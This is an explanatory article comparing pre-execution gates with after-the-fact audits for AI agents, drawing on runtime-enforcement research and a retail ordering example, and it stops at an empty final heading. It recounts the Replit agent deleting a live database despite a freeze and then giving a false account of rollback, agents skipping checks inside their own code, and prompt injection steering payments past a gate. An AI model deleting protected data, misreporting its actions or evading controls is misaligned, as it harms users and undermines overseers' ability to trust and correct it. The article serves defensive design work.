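# Checking an autonomous system's actions before they execute, compared with reviewing them afterwards

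## What is checked, when, and by whom

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Stock-trading programs and heating controllers have worked this way for decades. AI agents are a newer kind of autonomous system that use a language model to plan a task and then use software tools to place an order, change a record or pay a bill. The operator of an autonomous system is still responsible for what it does, and has two main ways to keep its actions within acceptable limits. An *execution-time check* tests a proposed action before it takes effect and can stop or change it. In an *after-the-fact review*, or audit, people or software use records to examine completed actions.

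Checking an action before it executes can prevent harm, but it means judging the action before anyone has seen its results. Those results are available in a later review, when it is too late to prevent them. How much each limitation matters depends on the action, especially how fast it has to happen and whether anyone can undo it.

### The action loop

An autonomous system repeats an *action loop* in which it observes the state of the world, decides, acts, and observes the result, which informs its next decision. A mistake in one step can therefore cause mistakes in later ones. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and, as a result, reorders too much or too little stock in later steps.

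In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call the sequence of steps an agent takes in its loop an execution path. Each step has a type, an input and an output. The same agent may take a different path each time it does the same task, and they have observed paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. An operator therefore has no single behaviour to approve in advance.

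Control is possible at four moments. The first is design, before the loop starts, when the operator decides which tools and accounts the agent may use. Some rules don't need to be tested at every step. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an operator can check at deployment or at the start of a task whether the agent's documentation is complete, whether its code matches the registered version, and whether the current hour falls within its permitted hours.

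The next stage is the proposal, when the agent has decided on an action but has not yet executed it. Execution-time checks run at this stage. The *gate* is the component that applies a check and allows or refuses the action. It can use the proposed action, the path so far and the organisation's records, but not the action's outcome.

Actions can also be checked while they execute. A payment that clears in a second leaves almost no time for this, but a robot takes long enough to lift a crate that conditions can change. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated a robot arm on a mobile base and introduced faults after the gate had approved a movement, such as excessive force or a person walking into the work area. Systems that only filtered actions beforehand detected none of these faults, and a system that also monitored the movement detected 61.3 percent.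 Both results largely follow from the simulation's design. The filters had no way to monitor the movement, and the 61.3 percent mostly reflects a detection probability, 0.60 on average, that the researchers had chosen. The simulation does make clear that approval to start an action is no evidence of how it will go.

The last time to check an action is after it takes effect, when a reviewer can read the record, try to recover what was lost, and change the rules for future actions.

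### Who does the checking

A gate protects little if the agent controls it. Many agent frameworks place safety checks inside the agent's own program, and Kaptein and colleagues object that an agent able to write code could bypass them. They want the gate outside the agent, where every action must pass through it before reaching its target. Even then, they assume that the software environment lets the gate intercept every action, an assumption that an agent running its own code might break. Qin and colleagues build on the same separation, with the agent proposing actions and a separate layer deciding which may execute.

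Organisations have long arranged human work this way. Accountants call it segregation of duties. One person authorises a transaction, another records it, and a third reviews it, so no individual controls the whole transaction.

IMDA describes four arrangements for human oversight of an AI agent. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent uses *escalation* at every significant step, which means holding an action until a person decides on it. In the third, it escalates only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, a person only observes, and an audit may follow. One company can use several arrangements at once. At Dayos, a software firm whose case IMDA reports, the agent handles about 60 percent of internal IT requests unaided, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30 percent need an engineer's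 sign-off before anything executes. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

### Older names for the same division

Accounting distinguishes *preventive* from *detective* controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines both in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. A preventive control aims to avoid an unintended event, and a detective control aims to discover and correct one after it occurs. The main difference is timing, so the same activity can often serve as either. For example, matching benefit applicants against a government database is a preventive control if the agency does it before paying them and a detective control if it does it afterwards.

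GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they "generally offer the most cost-efficient use of resources", and to add detective controls where a risk calls for both. GAO also says that the value of a detective control depends on how promptly someone corrects the problems it finds.

Review after the fact covers two jobs that are easily confused. Staff who reconcile inventory against the books are operating a detective control, while a manager or auditor who later checks whether they did this properly is examining that control. The State of New Jersey's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) warns that treating internal audit and internal controls as interchangeable can leave gaps in oversight.

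Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs share an environment, call the two approaches *regimentation* and *sanctioning*. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007) explain regimentation as making a violation impossible. An electronic chess program, for example, offers no way to move a rook like a bishop. At a physical board a player can make that move, and a referee has to notice it and order the player to take it back. Grossi and colleagues call this second approach enforcement. Each rule enforced this way needs two more rules, one specifying who looks for violations and how often, and one specifying what happens when they find one. If nobody looks, the violation has no consequence, as when a driver speeds on a road without police.

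These researchers did not recommend regimentation everywhere, partly because it can slow a system down. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making every courier wait while the addressee opens the parcel, but it would deliver far more slowly. Another reason is that rules have justified exceptions. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the case of a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency, which a car with a hard speed cap would not allow. Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a small number of rules and enforce the others.

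Sanctions carry over to software less well than regimentation does. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, observes that sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. It is far from clear that a purchasing program values anything a fine could take away. Review of an AI agent therefore has to work mainly through correction, such as recovering the money, narrowing the agent's permissions or rewriting a rule. The findings can also inform the checks that decide whether the agent's next task may start.

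### An order for 500 cartons

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent proposes to buy 500 cartons of goods at $40 each, for a total of $20,000. The retailer has $12,000 left in its budget and warehouse room for 350 cartons. The supplier sells in lots of 50. Company policy requires a manager to approve orders above $10,000 and allows purchases only from listed suppliers. This supplier is listed.

Actions are subject to two kinds of constraint. A *feasibility constraint* comes from resources or physics, such as budget, stock, capacity or lead time. A *compliance constraint* comes from law, contract or company policy.

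| Limit | Kind | Check before the order goes out | Reviewer a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 of budget | Feasibility | Fails by $8,000 | Finds a $20,000 commitment the budget cannot cover |
| Room for 350 cartons | Feasibility | Fails by 150 cartons | Finds 150 cartons without a place, if the goods have arrived |
| Lots of 50 | Feasibility | Passes: 10 lots | Finds nothing wrong |
| Approval above $10,000 | Compliance | Holds the order for a manager | Finds no approval on file |
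| Listed suppliers only | Compliance | Passes | Finds nothing wrong |

Before the order goes out, the check compares a few numbers, searches a list and blocks the order, so no money moves and the agent can propose a smaller one. A reviewer establishes the same facts a week later, but by then the supplier expects $20,000 from the retailer. IMDA singles out contracts and sales as hard to reverse because they create further obligations. The supplier may agree to cancel if it has not yet shipped the cartons, but after that, cancelling would be a favour to the retailer.

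A manager's approval can make a $20,000 order compliant, but it can't create warehouse space for the goods. An overfilled warehouse is usually obvious, whereas cartons from an unlisted supplier look like any others and can be identified only by checking the supplier against the list.

This gate would miss some problems. An order for 200 cartons costs $8,000 and passes all five tests, even if the agent has misread demand and the shop sells only ten cartons a month. A reviewer with the sales figures would see the mistake. The agent might also place two orders of 150 cartons on the same day. Each costs $6,000 and needs no approval, so no manager sees the $12,000 total. To stop that, the retailer needs a gate that keeps track of earlier orders and applies a *path-dependent rule*, one whose result for an action depends on what was done before it.

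Feasibility limits change in any case. Ghoroghi, writing about heating and power in buildings, notes that every permitted command uses some shared capacity and leaves less for the next. After the first order for 150 cartons, the retailer has $6,000 and room for 200 cartons left, and a gate still using the old figures would allow too much. Ghoroghi adds that blocking a command guarantees only that the command does not run, not that the physical condition behind the rule holds. The retailer's gate could refuse every oversized order and the warehouse could still overflow from customer returns, so somebody has to monitor the warehouse as well as the orders.

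### What counts as better control

No single number will do. Kaptein and colleagues show why with a gate that blocks every task: it has a perfect record on violations and produces nothing of value. They state the operator's aim as a constrained maximum,

maximise E[Σu] subject to E[Σv] ≤ B,

where *u* is the value of a task, *v* the probability that the task ends in a violation, and *B* the amount of expected violation the organisation will tolerate. The sums run over all the tasks its agents are carrying out. With *B* at 0.1, the organisation accepts an expected one-tenth of a violating task at any moment. The formula is a way of thinking about the trade, and Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiment with it. An operator who wants to apply it has to measure several things separately.

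**Violations prevented** is the share of forbidden actions that the gate stops. In 1,000 simulated trials, Qin and colleagues' gate blocked 490 unauthorised actions and let 17 through (*missed violations*), so it prevented about 97 percent.

**False blocks** are refusals of acceptable actions. The same gate made none across 493 authorised actions. Qin and colleagues attribute this to their simulation's clear line between allowed and forbidden actions, and they expect false blocks in real use. Operators also need to know *gate precision*, the share of refusals that are correct, which depends heavily on how rare violations are. About half of the simulated actions were unauthorised. If only 10 of 1,000 orders were forbidden, a gate that stopped all 10 but also refused 1 percent of the 990 acceptable ones would refuse about 20 orders, half of them wrongly.

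**Tasks completed** measures how much the agent still gets done under the check. The agent may still finish a task after a refusal if it finds an acceptable alternative, so counting refusals alone can overstate how much a gate hinders the agent's work.

Delay varies widely. The simulated gate took less than a microsecond on average, because it only compared structured data with fixed rules. An order that needs a manager's approval waits until the manager looks at it, and a large fleet of agents can produce more requests than people can review carefully.

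**Tail cost** is the cost of the rare worst runs. Suppose one order in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $50,000, an average of $50 per order. A check that prevented this loss but caused delays that cost $50 per order would leave the average unchanged, but a firm that could not survive a $50,000 loss should still want it.

**Losses recovered** can justify the cost of review, which cannot prevent an error the first time it happens. If the supplier takes back 200 of the 500 cartons and keeps 15 percent of their price, the retailer recovers $6,800 of the $8,000 it overspent, before paying for the reviewer's time and the return freight.

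## Where a check can intercept an action

An operator can place a check at any of several stages between an AI agent's instructions and whatever the agent's action changes. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the check's position determines which operations are visible and which effects it can block.

| Position | Information available | What it can stop | What it misses |
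|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | All the text the model receives | Nothing by itself | Any action the model takes regardless |
| The agent's own reasoning | The task, the rules and the history so far | Actions the agent judges to be forbidden | The agent's own misjudgements |
| Permissions on tools | Which agent, which tool | Whole types of action | Amounts, recipients, earlier steps |
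| Gate on each tool call | The call's details and any history the gate keeps | Single calls and forbidden sequences | Effects that never appear in a tool call |
| Operating system | Programs, files, network connections | Effects on that machine, whichever program causes them | The meaning of content, and effects inside other services |
| The resource itself | Every request that reaches it | Any change to that resource | The purpose of the request, and all other resources |

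### An instruction in the prompt

The easiest control to add is a rule in the prompt, the text a language model receives along with its task. A prompt can contain any rule that can be put into words, even rules about tone or clarity that are hard to test with software. But the prompt can't stop a forbidden action once the model has produced it.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system was to change, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. SaaStr wrote afterwards that the agent had kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings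 in capital letters, and that Replit's platform offered no way to enforce a freeze. The development version of the app also used the same database as the live one, so there was no barrier between the agent's command and the live data.

The agent then generated text saying that it had panicked and that a rollback would not work. The claim about the rollback was false, since Lemkin recovered the data by hand, and the claim about panicking deserves no more trust. To find out why an agent acted, a reviewer needs better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

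Kaptein and colleagues say that prompting makes forbidden actions less likely but does not rule any of them out. According to *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system for turning written policies into gates, an agent whose rules are only in its prompt typically finishes the visible task while silently breaking a rule.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which analyses AI agents as if they were operating systems, explains that the model receives the operator's rules and any untrusted material together, as one body of text. Someone may therefore override a rule, however well it is worded, by planting an instruction in an email or a web page. This attack is called prompt injection.

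### The agent's own reasoning

Some researchers want to put more of the control inside the agent. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) draws on workplace compliance research suggesting that people follow rules more reliably when they understand them than when the rules are merely enforced. The paper argues that a language model can likewise apply a rule's purpose to cases the rule's author did not foresee.

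In one design, before each consequential action, the agent identifies what it intends to do, collects the rules that apply, reasons about whether they permit the action, and then proceeds, corrects the action or escalates to a person. The rules range from company-wide ones to temporary ones for events such as a supplier disruption, and each should include the reason for it. A separate server stores the rules and logs the reasoning, but the instruction to run the check is in the agent's prompt.

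Bandara and colleagues tried this on a supermarket supply-chain system, running each of four scenarios ten times with different wording. The agents made the correct decision in 38 of the 40 runs. All 19 escalations were justified, and the check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

The one missed escalation out of 20 matters more than the 19 correct ones. It occurred in a scenario where an agent proposed a $45,000 order under a rule that required a person's approval above $10,000. The agent escalated the order in nine of ten runs. In the remaining run, it retrieved the right rules, noted the conflict and still reached the wrong decision. A line of ordinary code comparing the two amounts would have caught the order every time.

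Forty runs are also too few to pin down the error rate. If the runs were independent, two errors would be consistent with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 17 percent. All the runs came from one workflow, and no external gate handled the same tasks, so the test cannot support the paper's claim that internal reasoning is more robust than outside enforcement. Bandara and colleagues also argue that agents can generalise, citing a scenario in which a manipulative input steered an agent towards an unlisted supplier. But a rule already limited the agent to listed suppliers, so searching the list would have caught the problem. They did not test prompt injection systematically, and they recommend adding a deterministic check where an operator needs certainty.

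Even when an agent correctly judges that an action is forbidden, it may still take it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites evaluations in which a refusal in text did not reliably predict whether the agent would take the forbidden action. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company builds external controls, object in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) to any check inside the agent's own program. They argue that whatever breaks the agent can also break the check, and that the same team changes both under the same pressure. They accept that such checks are simpler, faster and sufficient when an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with no outside parties, and never has to prove to anyone else what it did. A purchasing agent that orders from suppliers does not meet those conditions.

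### Permissions on tools

Software outside the model enforces permissions, so if an operator does not give an agent the email tool, no prompt can make the agent send an email with it.

A permission usually depends only on which agent is asking and what type of action it requests. Kaptein and colleagues write this as a function that returns 0 if the action type is on the agent's allowed list and 1 otherwise. The result doesn't depend on the amount, the recipient or the earlier steps. The retailer's purchasing agent needs permission to use the ordering tool, and that permission covers an order for 500 cartons as well as one for 5. Similarly, an agent that may read a customer database and send email has all the permissions it needs to leak the database.

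Another weakness concerns whose authority the agent is using. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requests a task, the model that chooses the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Valid credentials therefore do not establish that the user had a right to the action. Security researchers call an intermediary that uses its authority on behalf of someone without that right a confused deputy. Some companies let an agent use an employee's login, which also makes later review harder because, as Oswal and Cadeddu note, reviewers cannot tell the agent's actions from the employee's in the logs.

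### A gate on each tool call

An external gate can use details that a permission leaves out. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the gate holds each action an agent attempts and builds a description that includes the action's type, parameters and context. A program called a policy engine then checks the description against the rules. If the rules allow the action, the gate releases it to the tool; otherwise, the tool never receives it and the agent gets a message about the refusal. The gate can also add credentials to a request just before sending it, so the agent never has to hold them.

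A gate needs reliable facts. The *NOMOS* gate uses only real tool results and what the user wrote, and ignores the model's own claims. If the retailer's agent stated that a manager had approved an order, a gate of this kind would check for the approval in those sources.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected object to pass through the check that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act without going through the check.

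Kaptein and colleagues make a related distinction between voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the gate but could skip the call, and enforced compliance, in which no action can execute without passing through the gate. A design can appear to enforce compliance while leaving it voluntary. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the agent asks for authorisation, receives a decision, and then proceeds or does not. This enforces the rules only if the agent cannot reach the payment system or the supplier without asking.

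### Scoring an action against its history

Kaptein and colleagues also set out, in general form, what a gate should calculate. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. They treat each rule as a function,

π(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared state) → a number from 0 to 1,

which gives the probability that executing the action would violate the rule. The function has to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result.

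A gate that takes the path into account can enforce rules that depend on it, such as a limit on the day's total orders. It can keep a few running values, such as the number of steps or whether a manager has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path each time. Shared state covers facts that no single agent's path contains. If two purchasing agents each order 150 cartons for $6,000, only a record covering both would show the $12,000 total. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that must keep information about pending deals away from its traders. An agent on the advisory side and one on the trading side could breach that barrier even if each stayed within its permissions.

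*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that 64 software projects provide for coding agents. Of 1,361 rules, 16 percent depended on the order of events or the movement of data, and 81 percent of the projects had at least one such rule.

A gate normally applies many rules at once. Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into one:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

If one rule gives 0.1 and another gives 0.2, then v = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. They describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one rule, which is correct if the violations are independent, but they do not state this assumption. The true probability would be 0.20 if every action that broke the first rule also broke the second, and 0.30 if no action could break both.

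With more rules the error can be much larger. Twenty rules that each give 0.05 combine to 0.64, but if all twenty depend on the same doubtful fact, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can together block an action that no single rule would block. Most practical rules avoid the problem because they return only 0 or 1, so a single violation makes v equal to 1.

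Only the score at a task's last step counts towards *B*, the organisation's budget for expected violations, so a violation at an earlier step can go uncounted. One of the paper's example rules gives a score of 1 when a high-risk agent proposes an external action, such as an email, without approval. If the gate let the email through and the task then ended with a harmless internal step, that rule would score 0 at the end and add nothing to the budget.

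The budget also requires scores that are real probabilities. Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein is affiliated, has built a product on this framework, but the product's scores are only severity ratings, so a budget of 0.1 cannot yet be read as a probability. Calibrating the scores would take far more data on actual violations than anyone has collected.

The gate's log is also an audit record, and an operator can run the same rules on logs after actions have executed. Kaptein and colleagues treat this later evaluation as a fallback, though it is the only option when a company uses an outside agent service that provides logs but no way to intercept actions. They rank the gate above later evaluation only for rules that a gate can evaluate, not for a reviewer's judgement of how an action turned out.

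### The operating system

A check on tool calls can cover only what appears in those calls. A tool may start a program that changes files or opens network connections, and these effects may not appear as separate calls. They do pass through the operating system, so a check there can cover them whichever program is responsible.

Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to do this on Linux. They compared it with three checks that examine tool calls: a language model that judged each call, a set of fixed text patterns, and FIDES, a system that tracks where data came from. The test used 38 rules from real software projects and 190 sequences of agent work, 114 of which contained a violation. ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of the violations, and the other three detected between 34 and 40 percent. All four performed about equally well when the tool call was itself the forbidden action. ActPlane's advantage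 came mainly from detecting violations that took effect less directly.

The position of the check seems to account for the higher detection rate. A version of ActPlane that gave agents no explanation for a refusal still detected 75.4 percent of violations, although agents complied after only 31 percent of those detections. However, the gap is this large because two thirds of the violations in the test were indirect. It would be much smaller for an agent whose violations were mostly direct.

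False blocks were common at both levels. ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 acceptable sequences, almost always because a rule was too broad, and the tool-level checks did so in 24 to 28. ActPlane caused little slowdown. With 32 rules, it slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9 percent. With 100 rules, it slowed compiling the Linux kernel, a much more demanding job, by up to 8.4 percent.

Zheng and colleagues also ran ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something unsafe. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, but also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks where the agent had acted safely without it. The 28 cases it missed involved harmful chat messages, unsafe text inside files, and changes inside a separate service, such as a database.

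Those misses occur because the check runs at the level of the operating system. An operating system handles programs, files and connections, so the retailer's purchase order would appear there as a message to the supplier's website, whether it was for 200 cartons or 500.

ActPlane lets agents write some of the rules, because an agent that has read a project's files can work out details such as which command runs the tests. An agent can add restrictions but cannot weaken those that the operator loaded before it started, and only the operator's rules carry a guarantee. The gate in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* similarly lets the data's owner set limits that the agent's builder can only tighten.

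### The resource itself

An operator can also put the check in whatever the action would change, such as a database or a bank account. Replit did this after the deletion. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Masad announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads its contents through a read-only copy. This protection no longer depends on the model following an instruction.

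On Replit, an agent can still affect the live database by changing the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, because the change reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protection at that point depends on the user reading the warning. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a code freeze.

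A check at the resource applies to every request that arrives there, but it covers only that resource's part in the action. If the retailer's bank capped the purchasing agent's card at $12,000, the cap would stop a $20,000 card payment however the agent made it. It would not stop the agent from ordering 500 cartons on credit, or from spending less than $12,000 on more cartons than the warehouse can hold. The retailer would need a gate on the ordering tool to stop those orders, and could keep the cap in case an order got past the gate.

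## Turning written rules into checks

Companies write most of their rules for people. A manager can work with "deliver within 30 days" or "pay a reasonable price", but a gate needs a test that a program can run on a proposed action before anyone knows the outcome. For some rules no such test exists, so the operator can only review compliance afterwards.

### What a gate can enforce by refusing

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of a monitor that follows a system step by step and can halt it just before a forbidden step. Like any gate, the monitor has no information about later steps or about what the system might have done instead.

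Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "this never happens". The monitor checks one run at a time, so whether a run breaks the rule can't depend on other runs. The system might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that a later step might repair. The monitor also has to block a violation at some definite step, so every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

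A spending cap fits this description because the gate can refuse any order that would exceed it, but a rule that something must happen does not. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't guarantee the service because the seller may do nothing.

Other rules can't be checked from a single run because it contains too little information. Suppose the retailer forbids its agent to reveal one supplier's bid to another. An email reveals something about the bid if a different bid would have led to a different email, but the monitor has only the email the agent wrote. Schneider notes that monitors deal with such cases by enforcing a stricter rule, such as sending no messages after reading a certain file. That rule would protect the bids but also block a harmless question about a delivery address.

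### Holding back and adding actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress actions and insert its own. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, give the example of a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. When an agent takes some apples, the monitor holds the action back. If the agent's next action is to pay, the monitor releases both together. Otherwise it issues a warning and drops the transaction, so an outside observer never sees anyone take apples without paying.

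Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that this method can enforce every safety property that a program can test, provided that doing nothing is allowed. It can also enforce some rules that require something to happen, such as a rule that any run in which the system does anything must eventually include an audit. The monitor withholds every action until the audit step arrives. This depends on the run repeatedly reaching points where everything so far is acceptable, so that the monitor can release what it has held.

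When obligations overlap, there may never be a moment when all of them are settled. For example, a rule may require every order to be followed eventually by an invoice, while the retailer always places a new order before the last invoice arrives. A monitor that must leave acceptable runs unchanged cannot enforce this rule.

This research uses two standards for monitors. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) calls a monitor sound if it always enforces the rule, which for a gate means missing no violations, and transparent if it intervenes only when necessary, which means blocking no permitted actions.

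Suppression works only while the action can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to have sent it. A purchase order has the same problem if the agent's next step depends on the supplier's answer. A monitor also can't insert an action that needs a key it doesn't have, such as a manager's digital signature. Editing monitors are also harder to combine. Schneider's halting monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules, but Bauer and colleagues warn that one editing monitor may insert an action that another forbids.

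### Events outside the gate's control

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules with time limits. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by observing the failure, counting ticks and refusing logins. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because a fourth tick without a delivery breaks it and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

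The delivery rule is still a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be undone. Schneider had already noticed that a monitor cannot enforce real-time limits, because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues generalized this into the condition that a monitor must be able to prevent the step that completes a violation.

Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, further divide actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, both or neither. The retailer's gate can suppress a purchase order. It can add a delay but can't undo one that has already happened. It can only observe customer returns.

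### Eight supply-chain rules

The same theory sorts the rules that a purchasing or shipping agent might have to follow.

| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? | What the gate needs | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $12,000 | Yes, by refusing the order | Total committed so far | Whether the purchases were useful |
| Buy only from approved suppliers | Yes, by refusing the order | The current list | Whether each supplier should stay on it |
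| Get approval above $10,000, including split orders | Yes, by holding the order | Recent unapproved orders | Purchases spread over a longer period |
| Inspect goods before shipping | Yes, if it controls dispatch | An inspection result for each batch | Whether the inspection was thorough |
| Book warehouse space with every order | Yes, by releasing order and booking together | The order it is holding | Whether the space was really free |
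| Deliver within 30 days | No | – | Which deliveries were late, and why |
| Allocate scarce stock fairly | Only a numerical substitute | Each customer's share so far | Patterns across customers |
| Pay a reasonable price | Only a numerical substitute | Recent quotes | Whether the price was reasonable |

A gate can still help with the delivery rule by rejecting a supplier who quotes 35 days or sending a reminder on day 25, but it can't guarantee that the goods will arrive by day 30.

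Whether an allocation is fair depends on what the company means by fair. If it means equal shares by the end of the year, an uneven shipment in March doesn't break the rule, and refusing it would be a false block. If it means that a customer's name should make no difference, checking the rule requires knowing what another customer would have received, and a single run doesn't include that. A gate could enforce a limit of 40 percent of the stock per customer, but a company could stay within that limit and still treat its customers unfairly.

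All these results assume that a program can decide whether a sequence of actions complies, but nobody has written such a program for "reasonable". The retailer might replace the word with "no more than 10 percent above the average of the last three quotes". The gate would then enforce that limit, but a reviewer would still have to notice if all three quotes were inflated.

### Two orders for $6,000

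As a test on a single order of amount *a*, the retailer's approval rule is:

hold the order if *a* > $10,000.

Two orders for $6,000 both pass this test, although one for $12,000 would not. The corrected rule is path-dependent:

hold the order if *a* + *U* > $10,000,

where *U* is the total of all orders from the past seven days that no manager has approved. When the agent proposes the first order, *U* is zero and the order passes. When it proposes the second, *U* is $6,000, the sum is $12,000, and the gate holds the order. If the manager approves, the approval covers both orders and *U* returns to zero.

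To do this, the gate has to store the amount and time of each unapproved order from the past week. *U* can never exceed $10,000, and the smallest order from this supplier is a lot of 50 cartons for $2,000, so the list never has more than five entries. A total for each calendar day would need only one number and a date, but it would let through two orders placed on either side of midnight. Some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, but Schneider expects real policies to need only modest amounts. Sharing the list among all the retailer's purchasing agents is harder than storing it.

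The corrected rule caps unapproved spending at $10,000 in any week. The manager still can't consider the whole purchase in advance, because the first $6,000 has already been spent when the second order appears. To allow that, the gate would have to hold every order until the end of the week and add them up, which would delay even the smallest purchase. The rule also holds the second of two unrelated $6,000 purchases made in the same week and misses related ones made eight days apart, so someone at the retailer has to decide what counts as one purchase.

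### How NOMOS compiles a policy

Writing each rule by hand takes time, and a company may have hundreds. *NOMOS* (October 2026) describes a compiler, built at the company Corners, that uses a language model for part of the work. A person first prepares a fixed vocabulary of conditions, such as "the user has not confirmed" or "the recipient is unknown". Each condition comes with code to evaluate it, a list of the tools that can change its result, and a list of the fields it reads. The compiler then works in four passes.

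1. An ordinary program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to conditions and tools, in the form "block this tool when this condition holds". It does this five times, and the compiler later keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the samples. The model never chooses whether a rule is a prohibition or a precondition, because in an earlier version it sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case.
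3. A program tests whether each candidate rule could work at all, and repairs or rejects those that could not.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a log of every repair and rejection.

The third pass does the most to make the rules usable. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The language model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. The compiler found the deadlock by comparing the blocked tools with the tools that can lift the block, and it exempted the two lookup tools from the rule.

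It found other defects with similar comparisons. Some rules required the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight's status, and others depended on a field that the tool doesn't have. In total, 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer had structural defects. After the compiler also merged duplicates and dropped minority candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate run without these tests, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. However, the deadlock test examines one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass it and still block each other.

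A rule can pass every structural test and still be wrong. In a telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. To catch such errors, the compiler replays the rules over recordings of an agent working without a gate and counts how often each rule would have refused a call in a run that completed its task. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler flags any rule with a refusal rate above 90 percent, and no airline or retail rule reached that level.

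### What the compiled gates achieved

The researchers tested the airline and retail rules on simulated customer-service conversations, using the open-weight model gemma-4-26B as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of rules written by hand.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
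| Changes executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline agent made far fewer changes under the gate but completed more tasks without violations, because most of what the gate refused would have been a mistake. The retail gain in tasks completed without a violation depends on how one reads the policy. It shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7 if a customer's single "yes" may cover several announced changes. A stronger agent might also break fewer rules unaided, which would leave the gate less to prevent.

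The researchers also tested compiled gates against prompt injection. In a banking simulation, the attacker achieved their goal in 46.5 percent of 288 runs without the gate and in none with it. The benchmark has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own. They acknowledge that several clauses in the policies for the other three simulations name what the attacks target.

The gate reduced task completion most in a simulation of the messaging service Slack, where the agent completed 90.5 percent of ordinary tasks without it and 14.3 percent with it. The gate blocked any action on a channel or link that the user had not named, but much of the agent's legitimate work involved channels and links it had found by reading messages.

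The zero for banking also leaves out some unwanted payments. The gate allowed transfers to anyone in the account's history. When a second model was the agent, planted text led it to make four payments of $10,000 to a known payee, in a task where the user had only asked a question. The gate allowed each one, and none of the three banking rules kept a running total.

### Errors between the text and the code

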